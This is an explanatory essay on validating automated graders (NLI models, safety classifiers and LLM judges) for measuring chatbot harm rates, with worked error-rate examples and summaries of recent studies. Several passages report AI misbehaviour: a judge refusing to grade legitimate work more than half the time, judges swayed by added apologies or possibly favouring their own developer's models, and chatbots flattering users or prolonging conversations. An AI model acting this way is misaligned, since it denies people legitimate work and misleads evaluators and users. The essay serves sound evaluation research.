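Suppose two chatbots each give harmful responses 4% of the time. The grader's sensitivity is 0.80 on both, but its specificity is 0.95 on the first and 0.90 on the second, which often quotes abusive messages in order to criticise them. The grader flags 8% of the first chatbot's responses and 12.8% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both using the first chatbot's error rates, the estimates are 4% and 10.4%. The correction widens the false gap from 4.8 points to 6.4 because it divides the gap by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.75 here. The gap would widen more if the grader had a lower J.

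Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this problem reversed the result. Two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on their answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table gives its estimated lead, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

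| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The judges' J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong estimate more extreme, and its confidence interval did not reflect the error. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left the intervals too wide to be useful. The judges graded correctness rather than harm, but the same algebra applies to any grader with two labels, including an NLI model with a cutoff.

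PPI++, the only method that found the right direction, relies more on people. For each model, it starts with the share of answers that people marked correct in a labelled sample, $\bar{Y}$. It then adjusts for the difference between the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers and its rate on the sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

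The weight $\lambda$ approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate almost unchanged. Even so, PPI++ overestimated Gemma 3's lead by about nine or ten points.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out shared error rates, but using them can still give a wrong result when the difference is near zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. Correcting the scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

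With small validation samples, an evaluator can easily miss a difference in a grader's accuracy between chatbots. If the grader's specificity is 0.95 on one chatbot and 0.90 on another, testing it on 100 harmless responses from each would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. Using about 200 from each would reduce the margin to about five points. When two chatbots' rates of harm differ by only a few points, it's usually safer to spend the labelling budget on random samples of both chatbots' responses, estimate the rates from those labels, and use the grader only to make the estimates more precise.

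## Choosing between an entailment model, a safety classifier and an LLM judge

The main alternatives to NLI models as graders are safety classifiers, which developers train on responses that people have labelled for safety, and LLM judges, which are general language models that grade according to a prompt. The three types of grader differ most in how much of the evaluator's definition of the property they can use.

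| | NLI model | Safety classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the property | One sentence | The labels in its training data | A full rubric, with exceptions and examples |
| The user's request | Only if the evaluator writes it into one of the two texts | Part of the input in some designs | Usually in the prompt |
| Adding a property | Write a new hypothesis | Label more responses and retrain | Rewrite the prompt |
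| Repeated runs | Same score, apart from rounding | Same score, apart from rounding | Some verdicts may change |
| Cost per response | Very low | Very low | Higher, especially for the largest models |
| Open to inspection | Weights and probabilities | Weights and probabilities, if the developer releases them | A written explanation, and weights if the model is open |

The cost gap can be very large. On LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4 cost about 450 times as much as MiniCheck.

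An LLM judge's written explanation can reveal that it misread the rubric, but it may not describe how the model reached its verdict. NLI models give no explanation, but anyone with a copy can repeat the tests for shortcuts on the same weights. That may be impossible with a judge that a company hosts. While working on *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to switch to a newer Gemini model because Google no longer offered Gemini 2.0 Flash. They were testing that model, not using it as a judge, but a company can also withdraw a judge, and then nobody can reproduce its scores.

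Some LLM judges also refuse to grade. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as their judge, but it refused more than half the time, so they used GPT-4.1. An NLI model always returns a score, even for text it can't interpret.

### Comparisons on the same items

Few studies test an NLI model and an LLM judge on the same human-labelled texts. The closest evidence comes from three of the earlier comparisons, none of which involved refusals or dangerous instructions. All scores are out of 100.

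| Task | Measure | NLI model without training on the task | General language model | Small model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against a source | Balanced accuracy | 68 (SummaC-ZS) | 75 (GPT-4) | 75 (MiniCheck) |
| Detecting belief in a false claim | Macro F1 | 33 (BART-MNLI) | 50 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 62 (RoBERTa) |
| Detecting implied values | Accuracy | 64 (best of five) | 83 (GPT-3.5) | 98 (RoBERTa) |

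The ordinary NLI model came last each time. It trailed the general model by seven points on claim checking, which is close to entailment, and by 17 to 19 points on the other tasks. These gaps are only roughly comparable because the measures differ and the general models come from different years. The small trained models matched or beat the general ones, but the near-perfect score on values came from test data that closely resembled the training data.

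ChaosNLI allows a fourth comparison, on entailment itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 of its contested MNLI pairs to nine general language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose the majority label of 100 people for 64% to 72% of the pairs. RoBERTa Large, an NLI model from 2019, had matched that majority on 64% of the full set. On the task it was trained for, it did about as well as the weakest of the nine and eight points worse than the best. It has much larger deficits on beliefs and values, probably because grading those is a different task from the one it was trained for.

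### A small classifier against GPT-4 in 2023

Small models looked very capable in an early comparison between a safety classifier and an LLM judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do-Not-Answer*, 2023) collected 939 questions that a responsible chatbot shouldn't simply answer, such as how to find a buyer for stolen goods. Three annotators labelled six chatbots' responses as harmful or harmless. The researchers then trained Longformer, an encoder for long texts, on the labelled responses of five chatbots and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each chatbot. The judge, GPT-4, wasn't trained on these responses, but its prompt contained the annotators' guidelines.

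| Grader | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 87.1 |
| Longformer | 98.1 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| Always "harmless" | 96.6 | 50.0 | 49.1 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that classifiers with fewer than 600 million parameters gave results comparable to GPT-4's. Their accuracy was similar, but only 193 of the 5,634 responses were harmful, so accuracy mostly reflects performance on harmless responses. GPT-4's balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, was nine points higher than Longformer's. Based on Youden's J, the measured difference between two chatbots' rates of harmful responses would be about 84% of its true size with GPT-4 and 66% with Longformer. Still, Longformer ranked the six chatbots in the same order as the annotators did, while GPT-4 swapped two that were almost tied.

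Longformer performed worst on responses from LLaMA-2, only three of which were labelled harmful. The published scores imply that Longformer identified one of the three and wrongly flagged six other responses, while GPT-4 identified all three and wrongly flagged three others. The three harmful responses offered warm reassurance, and one promised to keep the user's secrets. The annotators considered them harmful because they could encourage over-reliance, but another team might have labelled them harmless. A classifier learns its annotators' view of harm, and someone who downloads it may not notice that this view differs from their own.

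A classifier like Longformer computes its label probabilities much as an NLI model does, and it can also learn shortcuts or fail on unfamiliar text. But it takes no hypothesis as input. Thousands of labelled responses define its "harmful" label, so an evaluator who wants a different definition has to collect new labels. With an NLI model, the evaluator can change the definition in seconds by rewriting the hypothesis, but the model may not apply the new definition correctly.

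Wang and colleagues also tested whether the classifier needed the question as input. Including it raised the macro F1 for detecting harm by 2.6 points on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 5 points on Claude's responses to a gain of 10 on LLaMA-2's. The LLaMA-2 result again depends on three harmful responses. Every question in the dataset was risky, and including the question probably matters more when a test mixes safe and unsafe ones.

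### How apologies and order changed verdicts

LLM judges can rely on surface wording too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked eleven judges from 2023 and 2024 to choose the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs or call a tie. The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs, but on only 47% to 59% of the 108 pairs about self-harm.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in their instructions. The annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written response when two were equally safe, whereas the judges were prompted to call a tie. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore have disagreed with the annotators on some pairs. The annotators had also trained with a detailed rubric, while the judges got two short examples.

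The tests of surface wording don't depend on human labels. In one, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each response with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In a more realistic test, they added apologies to all of one model's responses and measured the change in how often a judge preferred that model. They also measured the effect of swapping the order of the two responses.

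| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Win-rate change from apologies | Win-rate change from being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66 | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Command R | 62 | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | 62 | −2 | +1 | +13 |

The net preference is the percentage of pairs that the apologetic copy won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time. This test exaggerates the problem, because a very slight preference can decide between near-identical texts. However, a change of 15 points in a comparison of real responses could easily reverse a ranking. Making a response wordier without changing its meaning had an effect of at most about two points.

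Llama 3 70B agreed with people more than any other judge but still strongly favored responses containing apologies. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but agreed with people least. Evaluators therefore need to test a judge's robustness separately from its agreement with people.

An NLI model that grades one response at a time can't favour a response for coming first. It may be just as vulnerable as an LLM judge to an added apology, though, because the apology entails the hypothesis "This response declines the request".

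Some judges also changed their verdicts between identical runs at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. Servers process requests in batches, which causes tiny numerical differences that can decide close cases. The changes mostly cancelled out, so no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. This instability therefore matters more for decisions based on individual verdicts than for comparisons between models.

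### Validations from 2026

Two newer studies report judges that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether chatbot responses broke each of nine rules against behaviour that could make users dependent on the chatbot, such as flattery or invented personal experiences. On 90 responses, the judge's Cohen's kappa with human annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between two annotators. With so few responses, the 0.76 between annotators alone has a margin of error of about 0.14.

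On another 180 responses, 20 for each rule, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.65 and people had 0.73. The percentages of agreement varied a lot between rules and judges:

| Rule | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented personal information | 95 | 98 | 88 | 93 |
| No unsolicited flattery | 90 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| No tactics to prolong the conversation | 95 | 83 | 78 | 58 |
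| All nine rules | 87 | 82 | 79 | 72 |

Detecting an invented hobby is fairly easy, but deciding whether praise is excessive requires a sense of what the user's message deserved. The judges' verdicts on flattery were much less reliable, which the overall agreement doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage over the other judges because Huang and colleagues had revised the wording of the rules until its verdicts matched their own reading. All the annotators belonged to their research group.

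The choice of judge affected the violation rates much more than the ranking of the 26 chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 27.6% of checks for GPT-5.5 and 28.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.4 found them in 34.7% and 41.2%. Both judges ranked GPT-5.5 ahead, but its lead was 0.9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 points with GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues estimate that about four points of the difference between these judges could reflect favouritism towards Claude Opus models. They can't tell which judge is biased, since GPT-5.4 could also be too harsh on a competitor's models.

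Samway and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly responses endorsed actions that limit human rights, such as detention without charge, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). On 100 responses, the judge gave exactly the same rating as one graduate student 80% of the time and as another 62% of the time, while the students matched each other only 56% of the time. As the earlier comparison of human raters showed, a grader can agree with two people more often than they agree with each other by giving typical ratings, without being more accurate than either. Every pair of raters was within one point 95% to 98% of the time, so the judge was rarely far from either student. This is little evidence of whether it can separate conditional from strong endorsement.

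These results come from small samples and different tasks, so they don't prove that judges have become more reliable since *Safer or Luckier?* was published. Huang and colleagues asked narrow questions about single responses, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked which of two responses was safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend asking whether a response contains a specific kind of harm, which is close to how an evaluator should write an NLI hypothesis. Neither 2026 validation tested whether adding apologies to responses changed the judge's verdicts.

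### Comparing a model's answers with each other

An LLM judge can also check whether a chatbot takes the same position when someone frames a question differently. *VAL-BENCH* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the chatbot to explain why sweatshops harm workers, and the other why they are a necessary part of development. A chatbot with consistent beliefs should reject at least one premise.

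The judge scores each pair of answers from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. A pair gets 0 if the chatbot refuses one prompt and 2 if it refuses both. With $\bar{s}$ as the average over all pairs, the final score is

$$\text{consistency} = 25\,(\bar{s} + 2)$$

The result runs from 0 to 100 and doesn't depend on which position the chatbot takes. A chatbot with repugnant but stable views would therefore score highly, as would one that refused every prompt.

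Running an NLI model on the two answers would measure something different, namely whether one entails the other. "Sweatshops are wrong because they are unsafe" and "Sweatshops are wrong because they pay too little" express the same position, but neither entails the other. An evaluator could instead test whether each answer entails "The author believes that sweatshops harm workers" and compare the scores, but would have to write a suitable hypothesis for each of the 115,000 issues.

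Gupta and colleagues calibrated their judge on four sets of artificial answers with known properties. People also annotated 50 pairs from each set.

| Constructed answers | Intended score | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite positions | 0 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Same position | 100 | 99 | 81.5 |
| One refusal | 50 | 51 | 46.5 |
| Two refusals | 100 | 100 | 92.1 |

The LLM judge scored consistent and inconsistent answers 73 points apart, whereas people scored them 96 points apart, so differences between chatbots could appear about a quarter smaller than they are. Reversing the order of the answers changed scores by only about two points, and paraphrasing them raised scores by almost four.

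The choice of judge and prompt made a much bigger difference. With an earlier prompt, three candidate judges gave average scores of 56, 32 and 22 to answers that took the same position, which should have scored close to 100. The calibration exposed this problem before it could affect the results. But it included only clear agreement, clear disagreement and refusals, so it doesn't show how well the judge handles two hedged answers that partly overlap.

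### Why adding judges helps so little

Using several judges and taking a majority vote seems like an obvious way to reduce errors. It works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli measured this with a formula for the effective number of votes in a panel of $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors were unrelated, nine judges would count as nine votes. On the MNLI pairs, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the count above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

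Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The nine models came from seven developers, and the two most similar were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as certain.

Some of the correlation comes from the pairs themselves, because hard or ambiguous pairs mislead people too. By the same formula, ten people would count as about 5.8 votes, which is still far more than the nine models count as.

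The panel was right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs, and Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. That target is too high, because on similar pairs the majority vote of a second group of 100 people matched the first group's only 86% of the time. The panel also scored about the same as its best member on the MNLI pairs (71.8%) and 6.5 points lower than its best member on the SNLI pairs. But an evaluator can't know which judge is best without human labels, so a panel can still protect against picking a bad one.

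Li and colleagues' 32 models together described the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four people. When the study calculated effective votes from shared errors, all 32 counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 votes, no more than Kohli's nine. Choosing less similar judges worked better. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

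A grader with a different design might add more, as the question-answering metric did for the NLI metrics in *TRUE*. All nine of Kohli's judges were general language models, so the study doesn't show whether an NLI model would add information to such a panel. An evaluator with a few hundred labelled responses could find out by checking how often the NLI model and the judge get the same ones wrong.

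### When each grader is defensible

An NLI model trained on realistic unsupported claims is a good choice for checking claims against a source. For other properties, it is defensible if a single sentence can state the property, the response alone contains the evidence, and the evaluator has confirmed the model's accuracy on labelled responses from every chatbot in the comparison. The hypothesis "This response declines the request" may meet these conditions if refusal is defined narrowly, but "This response is harmful" usually will not.

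A safety classifier suits a large, continuing workload with a stable definition of harm. Anyone downloading one should read its annotation guidelines, since a label such as "unsafe" can mean very different things. The main constraint on training a new one is often the number of harmful examples. Wang and colleagues labelled more than 5,600 responses but found fewer than 200 harmful ones. Faulborn and colleagues needed only 1,320 labelled answers for their stance classifier, because none of its labels was so rare.

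An LLM judge is the better option if the verdict depends on the request, on written exceptions or on outside knowledge. It is also easier to adapt while the definition of the property is still changing. The evaluator should record the exact model and prompt, ask about one property at a time and validate each property separately. An easy extra test is to add an apology to some harmful responses and check whether the verdicts change. If the judge and one of the tested chatbots come from the same company, a second judge from another company can show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge, although two judges that agree may still share the same error.

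For rare violations in a very large collection, a cheap filter followed by a stronger judge can save most of the cost. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are harmful. The filter passes on 95% of the harmful responses and 10% of the harmless ones. The judge catches 90% of the harmful responses it grades and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Judge alone | Filter, then judge |
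|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge has to grade | 100,000 | 10,850 |
| Harmful responses caught | 900 | 855 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 297 |

The filter cuts the judge's work by 89% but misses 45 harmful responses that the judge would have caught. The reduction in false alarms would be smaller if both models wrongly flagged the same harmless responses. An NLI model could be the filter, with a low cutoff so that it misses few violations.

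Huang and colleagues looked for test questions by filtering 1.4 million English prompts from real ChatGPT conversations with a small Qwen model, then GPT-4o mini, and finally Claude Opus 4.6, which left 1,047 candidates. This is a sound way to collect examples, because a missed prompt doesn't make the others less useful, but it is a riskier way to measure how common a behaviour is. The filters found no cases in which ChatGPT suggested moving to another communication channel without being asked, so the researchers dropped that rule from the benchmark. Such cases may be very rare, or one of the filters may have missed them.

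Measuring how many harmful responses a filter misses is difficult when they are rare among the responses it rejects. In the example above, the filter rejects 89,150 responses, of which 50 are harmful, so a random sample of 2,000 rejected responses would contain about one harmful response. Before relying on the filter, an evaluator should run it on a separate set of responses that people have already labelled harmful, including indirect ones and ones that begin with a refusal, and count how many it rejects.
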